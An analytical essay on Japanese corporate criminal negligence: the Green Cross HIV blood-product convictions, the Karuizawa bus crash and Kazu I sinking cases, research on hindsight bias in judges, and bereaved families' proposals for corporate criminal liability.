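In February 2000 the Osaka District Court convicted three former presidents of Green Cross. According to *Drug company bosses jailed for selling HIV infected products* (2000), a BMJ news report, the presiding judge said that Renzo Matsushita, Tadakazu Suyama and Takehiko Kawano had put profits before safety. In 1986 Matsushita was president and Suyama was vice president and head of research. The court sentenced Matsushita to two years in prison and Suyama to 18 months.

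The two men appealed against their sentences but did not dispute their guilt, so the Osaka High Court did not have to resolve any dispute about foreseeability. Its 2002 judgment still examined in detail what they could have known. Suyama said he had thought that under 0.6 per cent of infected haemophilia patients would develop AIDS. The court replied that he could have foreseen a rate of around 10 per cent, citing the company's own documents. A document from a staff meeting in August 1985 gave an estimate that between 20 and 71 of Japan's 1,015 infected haemophilia patients would fall ill. In October a Teikyo researcher told the company to expect several hundred AIDS patients in Japan within a year or two.

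The High Court added that the executives would not have been excused even if the probability had been low. It said that human life outweighs every other interest and that nobody could tell the dead they had simply been unlucky. The court stressed that heated factor IX was already on sale, unlike the heated factor VIII that the Teikyo patient needed. If the old product offers patients nothing that the new one does not, even a small extra chance of death is a good reason to stop selling it. Without that context, the court's statement about human life would make almost all medicine negligent, because many useful drugs occasionally kill someone.

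Green Cross began selling heated Christmassin, the safer version, on 10 January 1986. Between 13 January and 10 February, it still sold a wholesaler the unheated batch that included the Osaka patient's bottles. The wholesaler delivered those bottles to the hospital in late March, so Green Cross had more than six weeks to recall them.

The defence said that a shortage of heated stock had forced the company to sell both versions. Managers had wanted 6,000 bottles in reserve and had only 3,326 by the end of January. But that target assumed sales of 2,000 bottles a month, partly because Green Cross hoped to win customers from competitors. It had recently sold at most about 1,450 a month, and by March it had too much heated stock. On 3 April, the day the Osaka patient received his last dose of the unheated product, Suyama attended a meeting with the company's American supplier at which someone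 noted that even 1,500 bottles a month would be too many.

Stopping sales would therefore have done patients very little harm, but Green Cross would have lost money, because it had large stocks of the unheated version and made more profit on it. The company told sales staff to keep supplying the unheated version to customers with whom they had strong connections, and to save the heated version for those whom competitors might win over. It also told them to say that the unheated product came only from Japanese plasma, which the executives knew was false. In January the company asked the Osaka hospital to wait until April for the heated version.

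The false advertising makes the convictions easier to accept, but also a less exact guide to cases where the company was honest. However, the High Court based the duty itself on the foreseeable danger and the lack of any need to keep selling the old product, and treated the advertising only as a reason for a heavier sentence.

Other companies were still selling unheated factor IX from American plasma, and the ministry had not told Green Cross to stop. The court counted this slightly in the executives' favour when sentencing, but held that a drug manufacturer has the first and final responsibility for its products. It reduced Matsushita's sentence to 18 months and Suyama's to 14 months, mainly because they had since apologised to the victim's family and each paid 30 million yen to settle a shareholders' suit. It refused to suspend either sentence.

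### An official who did nothing

Akihito Matsumura headed the health ministry's section for blood products from July 1984 to June 1986. Prosecutors charged him over both patients, arguing that he should have warned doctors and made companies withdraw the unheated products. On 28 September 2001 the Tokyo District Court acquitted him over the Teikyo patient and convicted him over the Osaka patient (Watts, 2001, *Japanese official found guilty in HIV-blood trial*). He received a suspended one-year sentence, according to Down To Earth's *Punished for good* (2001).

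Toshio Nagai presided over both Abe's trial and Matsumura's. After acquitting the doctor responsible for the Teikyo patient's treatment, the court could hardly have convicted an official for failing to prevent that treatment, unless the official had known much more than the doctor. By January 1986 Matsumura's position was different. He had himself sped up the approval of the heated products, and he had received the minutes in which the ministry's advisers said that unheated ones should be discontinued.

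His lawyers argued that he had no legal duty to act. They said the ministry could only ask companies to cooperate unless the minister used formal powers, which another section handled. They also said that companies and doctors had the main responsibility for preventing harm from drugs. The Supreme Court of Japan accepted much of this in *2005 (A) 947* (2008), the decision that made the conviction final on 3 March 2008. It said that an official's failure to act may lead to discipline, or make the state liable for damages, without making the official criminally liable.

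The justices thought this case was exceptional for three reasons. Many bottles contained HIV, and people who developed AIDS would very probably die. Doctors and patients could not tell which bottles were contaminated, and many did not understand the danger, so they could not protect themselves. And because the state had approved the products, companies were likely to go on selling them unless the state announced a clear policy. Companies had kept selling unheated factor VIII after the heated version came out, so Matsumura had recent evidence that they could not be relied on to withdraw a product themselves.

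In the Japanese text of the decision, the justices said that some users were already developing AIDS and that it was almost inevitable that many of these would die. They did not find that any particular patient would probably die. For someone responsible for a whole country's supply, the chance that at least one patient will die is more relevant than the chance that a particular patient will. If 500 patients each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal infection, the chance that at least one will die is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. Before the trials ended, Niwa had noted that "one in a thousand" can mean that one of every thousand patients will almost certainly die, or that nobody knows whether the drug will kill anyone. He doubted that the law should treat a nearly certain death as an acceptable risk just because there would be few victims.

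The justices held that Matsumura should have taken whatever steps were needed, including consulting other sections and urging companies to act voluntarily, though he did not have to order a recall himself. The lower courts had specified that he should have got the two companies with heated factor IX to stop selling the unheated version and replace unused bottles, and got doctors to avoid unheated products unless treatment was urgent and essential. The country had enough heated factor IX and other safer products, and doctors could stop bleeding in liver patients without factor IX. The justices found no serious legal or practical obstacle to any of these steps.

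Niwa reports that Matsumura had pointed to the large losses a recall would cause manufacturers. When asked why the authorities recalled wine containing antifreeze in 1985 but left blood products to the companies, he reportedly answered that wine concerned everyone, while blood products concerned only the patients who needed them. That may explain why a recall seemed less urgent to him, but those patients could not judge the danger themselves.

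## What separated the convictions from the acquittals

In 2026 courts convicted the presidents of two other transport companies, one over a bus crash and the other over a boat sinking. Both had said, like the JR West presidents, that the accident was unforeseeable.

### The Karuizawa ski bus

Early on 15 January 2016, a bus taking skiers from Tokyo to a resort went off a mountain road in Karuizawa. The crash killed 15 people, most of them university students, and injured 26, according to Jiji Press' *Bus Operators Found Guilty Again over 2016 Crash in Karuizawa* (2026). In June 2023 the Nagano District Court sentenced Misaku Takahashi, president of the bus company ESP, to three years in prison, and Tsuyoshi Arai, who managed its bus operations, to four. The Tokyo High Court upheld both convictions on 22 May 2026.

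The driver had tried to shift down on a steep descent and left the bus in neutral, which disabled its auxiliary brakes. The bus gained speed through several bends and entered the last one at about 95 km/h, slightly too fast to stay on the road. The courts attributed this mainly to the driver's lack of skill with large buses.

Arai had hired the driver on 29 December, knowing he had not driven a large bus for about five years. Arai gave him no driving or aptitude test, and the next day sent him out on a trip with an experienced colleague. Arai heard only that there had been no particular problem. On his third trip, the driver clipped a kerb and twice ended up in neutral before another colleague took over, but Arai did not ask how the trip had gone. Arai had reason to be careful, because he had once lost his operations manager's qualification after a new driver at an earlier company overturned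 a bus on a slope.

Takahashi knew by 5 January that the new driver had little experience with large buses. He felt slightly uneasy but assumed it would be all right. On the evening before the crash he went to the garage to meet the driver, but the bus had already left. He also knew that Arai was neglecting his job. In February 2015 government inspectors had found that ESP was not properly checking drivers before trips, training new ones or having them take aptitude tests. Arai wrote a false account of the company's improvements, and Takahashi put his seal on it.

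The courts held that Arai should have found out how well the driver handled a large bus, trained him if necessary and confirmed that he was ready before he carried passengers, and that Takahashi should have done this himself or made Arai do it. The courts in the TEPCO case had let Katsumata rely on the department responsible for tsunami measures, but Takahashi could not rely on Arai in the same way after the inspection and the false reply.

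The defence cited the JR West ruling and argued that nobody could have foreseen a licensed professional failing to brake. The High Court answered that the facts were different and that the defendants did not have to foresee each of the driver's mistakes. The trial court had said that vague unease was not enough but had found more than that, and the High Court agreed. Both men knew the route was difficult and the driver was out of practice, and neither had checked the driver's skill.

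The High Court added that letting someone drive a large bus on such a trip without checking their skills was much the same as knowingly using an unfit driver. Ignorance therefore did not help these defendants, although it had helped JR West's executives. The law required bus companies to supervise drivers' skills, and other companies tested new drivers, whereas no railway had calculated which of its curves could overturn a train.

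### The tour boat Kazu I

On 23 April 2022 the Kazu I left port on Hokkaido's Shiretoko Peninsula at about 10 a.m. with 24 passengers and a crew of two. It reached the cape, turned back in worsening weather and sank shortly after 1.20 p.m. Everyone on board died. Prosecutors charged Seiichi Katsurada, president of the boat's operator, with professional negligence causing death. They said he should have told the captain to cancel the trip or to abandon it soon after departure.

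On 17 June 2026 the Kushiro District Court sentenced a Hokkaido boat operator to five years in prison, the maximum, over a fatal sinking in 2022. His lawyers appealed immediately, according to Jiji Press's *Hokkaido Boat Operator Gets 5 Yrs over Fatal 2022 Sinking*.

The company's operating rules, which it had to file with the transport authorities, prohibited a trip if the boat might meet winds of 8 metres per second or waves of 1 metre. According to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan, forecasters were predicting winds of 15 metres per second and waves of 2 to 2.5 metres. Katsurada was also the company's operations manager, so checking the forecast was his job. Four days after the sinking, he told reporters that he had seen the official warnings and had agreed to the trip on condition that the captain turn back if the sea became rough, Jiji Press reported.

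At his trial he said they had agreed that the boat would be back before noon. The court did not believe him, because nobody had told the receptionist of any change, and she would have had to warn passengers about a shorter trip and arrange refunds.

The main dispute was about a hatch on the bow whose lid did not fasten properly. Waves threw the lid open, its hinge broke, and the sea poured in. Katsurada could not have known about the fault, and his lawyers argued that he therefore could not have foreseen the sinking.

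The court held that a defendant only has to be able to foresee enough of the chain of events to have a reason to take the precaution. Katsurada could foresee that strong wind and high waves might make the trip unsafe and kill someone, and that was reason enough to cancel it. Prosecutors had said that the waves might throw passengers around the boat or into water of about 3°C, or that the captain might lose control and hit rocks. The same boat had run onto a reef in June 2021 under the same captain.

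Neither of these things sank the boat, and the court convicted Katsurada even though he could not have foreseen what did. That seems right, because knowing about the hatch would not have changed what he had to do about the weather. The court's test is also compatible with the JR West rulings. Knowing that some train might derail somewhere gave the presidents no reason to start with the curve at Amagasaki, whereas the forecast gave Katsurada a reason to cancel this trip.

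The court's remarks on probability are harder to reconcile with the earlier acquittals. An expert testified that, if the hatch had been sound, about nine boats in ten would have got back. The court said even a slight chance of an accident would have required precautions, because the result could be so grave. As a general rule, this would contradict the TEPCO rulings, but the court did not need such a broad statement to convict Katsurada. A one-in-ten chance of not getting back is about a thousand times the highest yearly chance of flooding in Muto's briefing, and cancelling one boat trip is a much lighter precaution than closing a nuclear plant.

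### The cases compared

The table includes the Hotel New Japan because the JR West and Karuizawa defendants both had to deal with the hotel-fire rulings. It groups the blood-product charges by patient.

| Case | Outcome | Had people already been harmed? | Specific rule broken? | Did the warning point to a particular hazard? | Did it reach the defendants? | Cheap or safer alternative? | What others did | Organisation |
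|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JR West | Acquitted | No | No | No | No warning about this curve | Cheap for one curve, costly for all | Most had no ATS on curves | Very large |
| TEPCO | Acquitted | No | Disputed | Yes, but experts disagreed about the forecast | Muto and Takekuro, yes; Katsumata, one remark | Only a shutdown was at issue | Most did not adopt the forecast | Very large |
| Blood products, 1985 (Abe, Matsumura) | Acquitted | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Cryoprecipitate, with drawbacks | Most hospitals used the same product | Hospital department; ministry section |
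| Blood products, 1986 (Green Cross, Matsumura) | Convicted | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Heated product on sale | Some companies still sold unheated products | Drug company; ministry section |
| Morinaga | Production manager convicted | No | Company policy only | Only to ungraded chemicals in general | Through head office's policy | Certified grade or a simple test | Witnesses favoured a certified grade | Large company, one factory |
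| Chisso | Convicted | Yes | None central to the case | Yes, the plant's waste | Yes | Leave the outlet where it was | Little to compare | Large |
| Hotel New Japan | Convicted | No | Yes | Yes, the hotel's missing fire protection | Yes | Legally required equipment | The law set the standard | One hotel |
| Karuizawa | Convicted | No | Yes | Yes, one unchecked driver | Yes | Test and train the driver | Others tested new drivers | 18 drivers |
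| Kazu I | Convicted; appeal filed | No | Yes | Yes, the weather on the route | Yes | Cancel the trip | Local operators had the same limits | Three employees |

Most entries simplify a disputed question. The "What others did" entry for the Kazu I is especially rough because the other local operators had not yet started their season, so none of them had to decide whether to sail that day. However, several people who worked for them had warned the captain against being out that afternoon.

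With nine rows and seven factors, it is easy to find some combination that fits every result, so a good fit proves little. The cases are also a poor sample, because prosecutors chose most of them expecting to win, while citizen panels forced the trials of the TEPCO executives and JR West presidents. The incidents span nearly 70 years, during which the courts adopted the unease theory in one case and then rejected it. Judges also knew about the deaths when they decided how specific each warning had been, and that knowledge may have influenced how they described the warnings.

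The table can still rule out simple explanations, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a factor does not explain every result.

### Scientific certainty

Scientific uncertainty does not explain why some defendants were acquitted and others convicted. The courts convicted Chisso's managers and Morinaga's production manager even though none of them knew which poison was involved. In the JR West case, which ended in acquittals, engineers had known since 1972 how to estimate when a train would overturn.

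A narrower version works better. Uncertainty has helped defendants considerably when it was about whether harm was at all likely, but rarely when it was only about how the harm would happen. This distinguishes Chisso, where people were already ill, from TEPCO. It also fits the case of Katsurada, who had a forecast of dangerous weather but knew nothing about the hatch. It does not explain Morinaga, where the court convicted even though a poisonous substitute had seemed unlikely.

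### Seniority

After the Supreme Court cleared the JR West presidents, Hiroshi Yasuhara, a retired judge who advises bereaved families, said the ruling showed that criminal liability for major accidents is harder to establish for people higher up in a company, according to Japan Today. The Morinaga retrial slightly supports his view, because the court convicted the production manager but not the factory manager above him.

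Courts convicted the presidents of Chisso, Green Cross, the Hotel New Japan, ESP and the company that operated the Kazu I. ESP's president, Takahashi, received a shorter sentence than his subordinate, but Katsurada, the president of the Kazu I company, received the maximum.

Distance from the danger probably matters more than rank. The president of a company with three employees probably checks the weather himself, while the president of a railway with thousands of curves is unlikely to hear about any one of them. But leaders of large organisations are not always so distant. The heads of Chisso and Green Cross knew about the danger, and the courts convicted them. Distance also does not explain Muto's acquittal, because staff had briefed him in person on a 15.7-metre tsunami.

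Yasuhara could still be right about who reaches court. The table includes only people who stood trial, and prosecutors had declined to charge the JR West presidents and the TEPCO executives. If prosecutors often drop cases against senior people because it is hard to prove what they knew, the convictions of presidents would show only that the few strong cases succeeded.

### The burden of the precaution

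Several convictions involved precautions that were easy to take. Katsurada only had to telephone the captain, and Green Cross could have sold a safer product that it already had in stock. The TEPCO acquittals are consistent with this pattern, because the prosecution had to justify a shutdown, which was a much harder precaution to take.

The JR West acquittals are hard to explain by the burden of precaution alone, since installing automatic train stop (ATS) at the Amagasaki curve was cheap. The courts answered that nothing had singled out that curve. On that reasoning, the burden depends partly on how specific the warning is, because a company with only a general warning would have to take precautions in many more places. ESP, by contrast, could have checked the one driver who had not driven a large bus for years without retraining all the others.

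Burden does not fully explain Abe's acquittal either, because the court also gave a lot of weight to what most specialists would have done.

### A broken rule or earlier victims

The defendants in the Hotel New Japan, Karuizawa and Kazu I cases had all broken safety rules that applied directly to their work. But the convictions in the Chisso, Green Cross and Matsumura cases did not depend on a broken rule, and breaking one is not always enough for a conviction. After the Kumamoto department-store fire, the Supreme Court quashed three convictions even though the store had ignored repeated warnings to prepare for a fire.

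No rule was broken in the Chisso case or the 1986 blood-product case, but in both convictions the same waste or kind of product had already made people ill. So every conviction in the table except Morinaga, which relied on the unease theory, involved either earlier victims or a specific safety rule. The JR West case involved neither. Earlier victims do not guarantee a conviction, since the 1985 blood-product case involved them and ended in acquittal.

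A plausible reason for this pattern is that people often write safety rules in response to earlier accidents, so a defendant can learn from a rule about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone at his own company. The Kushiro court explained that operating limits for boats turn the known dangers of bad weather into numbers that a manager can apply. Katsurada did not have to work out for himself how a rough sea might kill someone. Similarly, the Tokyo High Court treated the legal duty to supervise drivers' skills as a sign that unskilled drivers were a well-recognised danger.

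When a disaster is the first of its kind, there are less likely to be earlier victims or a precise rule. The TEPCO case might have been an exception. Justice Miura thought in the civil case that existing regulations required protection from such a tsunami, but the criminal courts did not read them that way.

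## Hindsight bias and judging risk as it looked beforehand

Judges deciding whether a disaster was foreseeable already know that it happened. The law requires them to set this knowledge aside, because nobody can act on information that does not exist yet. Psychologists have found that most people do this badly. Once they know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. This bias works against defendants, so it gives more reason to doubt convictions than acquittals.

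### How knowing the result changes people's judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some students nothing about the result and told others that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it had. Students who were not told a result put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than those told nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

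Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some defeats. In a trial, the same tendency could make one warning stand out from everything else an executive read that year.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the result, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess how people who didn't know the result had answered. Courts have a similar task, since they must work out what somebody else could have foreseen.

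Hindsight also distorts memory. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Courts therefore have good reason to prefer documents from the time to later testimony, as the TEPCO judges did when notes of a 2008 meeting didn't support a manager's account. The finding also strengthens the testimony of the drivers at Yamazaki's trial. None of them said they had feared a derailment at the curve, even though hindsight would tend to make people remember being worried.

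Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the result, have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, reports that Chen and colleagues found a clear effect among 890 people in 2021, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but the result it quotes matches Seda and colleagues' almost word for word, so the two may describe the same project. The size of the effect is uncertain, at least for short texts about events that mean little to the reader. Researchers have tested negligence cases separately.

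### A precaution judged before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage. They told the students that the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. This follows a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

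One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator, and 24 per cent would have hired one. A second group heard nearly the same evidence at a mock trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In that group, 57.7 per cent found the city liable for negligence, although it had made the same choice as three quarters of the first group.

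The groups had only about 25 people each, and the students did not deliberate. The jurors received no instruction about the burden of proof, which protects defendants, especially in criminal trials. The experiment also does not show which group judged the flood risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet caused harm, which they call a foresight bias.

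### Do professional judges do better?

Professional judges alone decided the Japanese cases, so experiments on students are only a rough guide. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment published in 2016 by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan on 84 young German judges with one to eight years of trial experience. Each judge read about a criminal negligence case, either with or without the outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought it more foreseeable and more often found the defendant negligent. The difference in perceived foreseeability accounted for the difference in verdicts.

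Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked whether harm of some kind had been foreseeable, and knowing the outcome made no significant difference to the answers. They suspect that the question was too vague, so judges who knew the outcome may have understood it differently from those who didn't. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for Japanese law, because the test of concrete foreseeability requires judges to ask about the specific harm, and hindsight seems to distort their answers to that question most.

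In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) studied several common errors of judgment among US judges. Their sample was 167 federal magistrate judges, according to the legal website Above the Law. They concluded that the judges showed as much hindsight bias as mock jurors and other lay people (quoted in Conklin, 2022, *I Knew It All Along*). This may be too confident as a general rule, because Oeberst and Goeckenjan described the earlier evidence on judges as sparse and mixed.

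Judges have much more time in a real trial than in an experiment, but the extra time may not reduce hindsight bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan explain that the bias comes from trying hard to understand why something happened. People look for facts that led to the result and neglect those that pointed elsewhere. A long trial about the causes of a disaster gives judges more time to do this.

### What reduces the bias

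Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group the trial version with a warning from the judge on the tape, who reminded them that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning had almost no effect, and 56.0 per cent of the group still held the city liable.

Conklin thinks such warnings come too late. In an experiment with 132 people recruited online, he warned half of them about hindsight bias before they read about a case. On average, they put the likelihood of the injury at 41.9 per cent, while the others put it at 56.0 per cent. This is encouraging, but the experiment had no group that judged the risk without knowing about the injury, so nobody can tell whether the warning corrected the estimates or pushed them too low.

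Kneer and Skoczen's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* compared people's judgments of the same decision with and without a disaster. Participants read about a farmer who housed workers beside a river and spent money on new kitchens instead of flood barriers. In one version nothing happened, and in the other a flood killed a worker and his two children. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more negligent the farmer seemed when there was a flood, and how much more punishment participants thought she deserved.

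| Help given to participants | Gap in negligence | Gap in punishment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the chance of a flood before learning the result | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Read both endings and learned which was real | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Heard an expert say that the chance had been 5 per cent | 0.28 | 0.63 |

When people saw both endings or were given the expert's figure, the gap in negligence ratings was small enough to be due to chance. Kneer and Skoczen recommend the expert's figure most strongly, though showing both endings left a smaller gap in this story. People still wanted to punish the farmer more after the flood, whatever help they had received.

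Courts cannot easily copy the expert method. The participants received a single undisputed figure, whereas seismologists disagreed about the assumptions behind TEPCO's estimates. Knowing the outcome may also bias an expert who calculates the probability after a disaster. An estimate recorded beforehand avoids this bias, although its author may have had other reasons to make it low.

Some American scholars propose not telling jurors the outcome until they have decided whether the defendant was careless. This could hardly work for a famous disaster, and Oeberst and Goeckenjan think it impossible in German criminal trials because the harm is part of the offence.

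### What one disaster says about the earlier estimate

Suppose a careful operator correctly estimates that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, the top of the range in Muto's briefing. If the years are independent, the chance of no disaster in 40 years is (1 − 1/10,000)^40, or about 99.6 per cent. Among 1,000 such operators, about four would have a disaster in that time, although they had been just as careful as the rest.

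Now suppose a second operator makes the same estimate but the true chance is 1 in 100 a year. The chance of 40 years without a disaster is then 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent, so about two thirds of operators who underestimated the risk by a factor of 100 would also retire without one. A long safe record is therefore weak evidence that an operator estimated the risk correctly.

A disaster is much stronger evidence about the true risk. The chance of one over 40 years is about 33 per cent if the true risk is 1 in 100 a year, and 0.4 per cent if the estimate was right, so a disaster is about 83 times as likely under the higher risk. How much this should change someone's mind depends on how much they trusted the estimate beforehand. Someone who had put the chance of such an error at 5 per cent started with odds of 1 to 19 that the estimate was wrong. After the disaster the odds are 83 to 19, a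 probability of about 81 per cent. Someone who had put the chance at 1 in 1,000 should raise it only to about 8 per cent.

So it can be reasonable to trust an estimate less after a disaster. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) argues that courts should sometimes treat a bad outcome as evidence of a bad decision. The calculation partly supports this, but it shows only that the estimate was probably too low. The operator may have used the best science available and still been wrong. To find negligence, a court needs evidence about how the operator made the estimate, such as evidence that somebody ignored data or chose a method because it gave a comfortable answer. That evidence would show a bad decision even if no disaster had followed.

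### The L'Aquila trial

A trial in Italy illustrates this difference, though writers on hindsight bias often misdescribe it. An earthquake on 6 April 2009 killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila after months of smaller tremors. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Conklin says the court convicted the scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016) also describes the offence as a failure to warn the public of the coming earthquake.

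The seven had taken part in an expert meeting on 31 March 2009, six days before the earthquake. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, the prosecutors' case was that reassuring statements by De Bernardinis had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake. ScienceAlert reported that the trial judge, Marco Billi, blamed the scientists for a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk. He said they were not guilty of failing to predict the earthquake.

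In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Their lawyers had argued that the prosecution had not proved a clear causal link, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction on 20 November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

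A charge of false reassurance is less vulnerable to hindsight bias than a charge of failing to foresee a disaster. If the evidence did not justify telling people they were safe, the statement was wrong whether or not an earthquake followed, and a court can compare it with what the speaker knew at the time. The deaths may still make the earlier tremors look like a clearer warning than they were. Justice Kusano's theory about TEPCO has a similar advantage, since a court could compare the 2008 tsunami calculation with what the company told the regulator.

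### When a whole industry misses the danger

The Japanese courts also guarded against hindsight by looking at what other railways, power companies and regulators had done before the disasters. This is useful evidence because it shows how the danger looked to people who did not know what would happen. In considering TEPCO's defences, the Tokyo High Court also rejected arguments that depended on knowledge of the 2011 tsunami.

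But other companies' conduct is weak evidence if they never examined the danger or copied one another. If every company in an industry runs a yearly risk of 1 in 100, most can operate for decades without a disaster and come to regard their methods as safe. A court that relies on industry practice to avoid hindsight bias may therefore adopt the industry's underestimate of the risk.

Courts that overestimate past risks can also do harm. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) show in a theoretical model that auditors who expect judges to be biased will probably take excessive care. Extra care is less of a concern when a disaster could cost far more than the company owns.

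A precaution against a very large harm can be worthwhile even when the probability is low and everyone has estimated it correctly. In the shareholders' case, TEPCO's losses were put at about 13.3 trillion yen. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, Hand's formula would justify spending up to 1.3 billion yen a year on a precaution certain to prevent that loss, or about 53 billion over 40 years. That could pay for substantial building work, but closing the plant would almost certainly have cost much more than 1.3 billion yen a year. The formula comes from American civil law. The 13.3 trillion figure was also calculated after the accident, so TEPCO would have needed its own estimate of the damage in 2008.

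A court can take severity into account without treating the disaster as obvious in advance. It can ask what a competent person who took the possible harm seriously would have checked, given the information available then. In the JR West case, this could include the few curves where the speed limit dropped most.

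## The bereaved families' campaign to punish companies

Relatives of those killed in the Fukuchiyama Line derailment spent years trying to get JR West's executives convicted. After the acquittals, some concluded that the law was at fault because it let prosecutors charge only individuals. They now want the law to punish companies for such deaths, which they call organisational punishment (*soshikibatsu*).

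### From executives to the company

When the Supreme Court cleared the three former presidents in June 2017, Shigemi Omori, whose daughter died in the crash, said that "judicial authorities did not fulfill their role at all". The Japan Times reported that the ruling had prompted calls for a law allowing prosecutors to charge companies over large accidents.

Omori heads the main group campaigning for such a law, Soshikibatsu o Jitsugen Suru Kai (roughly, the Association to Realise Organisational Punishment). Nishimoto's conference slides on corporate guilt, *企業の刑事責任とCorporate Moral Agency* (2022), list its officers and advisers. The deputy head, Kunio Matsumoto, lost a relative when ceiling panels fell in the Sasago road tunnel west of Tokyo in December 2012, killing nine people. The lawyer Susumu Tsukui runs its office, and its advisers include the retired judge Hiroshi Yasuhara.

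The Sasago families had their own reasons to look beyond individuals. They wanted a criminal trial to establish what caused the collapse, who was to blame and how to prevent another, according to Japan Press Weekly. But the police had concentrated on people who held their posts at the time. One victim's father said the police should also have investigated those who approved the tunnel's design. The tunnel opened in 1977, so most of those people had probably left long before the collapse. One of the better arguments for making companies liable is that they can outlast the people who made their mistakes.

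The group published its draft law in a 2021 book. Parliament has not adopted the draft, and the derailment families were still asking for organisations to be punished on the crash's 21st anniversary, according to Bernama's *Survivors, Victims' Families Mark 21 Yrs Since Western Japan Derailment* (2026).

### What the draft law would do

The draft has two articles, which cover companies of any size but only fatal accidents. The first lets a court fine a corporation up to 5 million yen if anyone working for it commits the Article 211 offence in an accident arising from its business. The second allows a larger fine, up to the corporation's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) in the previous business year. This higher limit does not apply to the state or local governments.

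The second article matters a great deal for a large company. Five million yen would have bought JR West trackside ATS equipment for about four to six curves, so a fine of that size would hardly deter it, while a fine equal to its net assets could ruin it. The draft, as Nishimoto quotes it, contains no guidance for judges on choosing an amount between the two. It also leaves unclear whether "previous" means before the accident or before the judgment. If it means before the judgment, the worst accidents could lead to the lowest limits on fines, because a disaster can wipe out much of a company's capital.

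Japan already has many dual-liability provisions, which punish a company alongside its employee. The one in the Fire Service Act, in the version compiled by the Ministry of Justice, limited the fine to 3 million yen for a leak that kills someone. The families are asking parliament to extend dual liability to every kind of business.

That is probably easier to enact than a new offence, because lawmakers would not first have to decide how a company, rather than the people in it, can be negligent. The group still wants further study of a separate corporate offence like Britain's.

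Once prosecutors had proved the employee's offence, the company could avoid conviction only by showing that its own precautions against accidents were adequate. The campaigners hope this would also lead companies to disclose the facts, since a company that said nothing would be convicted.

The draft rests on what scholars call identification theory, under which the law treats the failings of a sufficiently senior person as the company's own. Here, the failing would be poor supervision of the employee. Nishimoto points out that a court has nothing to attribute to the company if nobody senior enough was at fault, or if nobody can say which employee committed the offence. The same gaps made it hard to convict anyone for the derailment.

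### The British offence

Britain had the same difficulty with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in March 1987, killing 193 people. A manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because the law at the time required proof that someone senior enough to represent the company was personally guilty. In *The story of corporate manslaughter*, Green traces the later change in the law to this and other disasters.

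The result was the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Almond and Arthur, in *업무상 사망에 대한 사용자의 형사책임*, an article on employers' liability for deaths at work, write that the Act aimed to deter companies from breaking safety law and to increase public confidence by showing that the government could control powerful firms.

Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of the organisation. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach. "Senior management" means people with significant roles in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how to run it. Jurors must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety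 law, and may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure.

| | Families' draft | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove | Someone working for the company committed professional negligence causing death | The way the company was run caused a death |
| Seriousness of the fault | Ordinary negligence | Gross breach, with senior management a substantial element |
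| Who must prove whether precautions were adequate | The company | The prosecution |
| Maximum fine | 5 million yen, or a sum up to the company's net assets | No limit |

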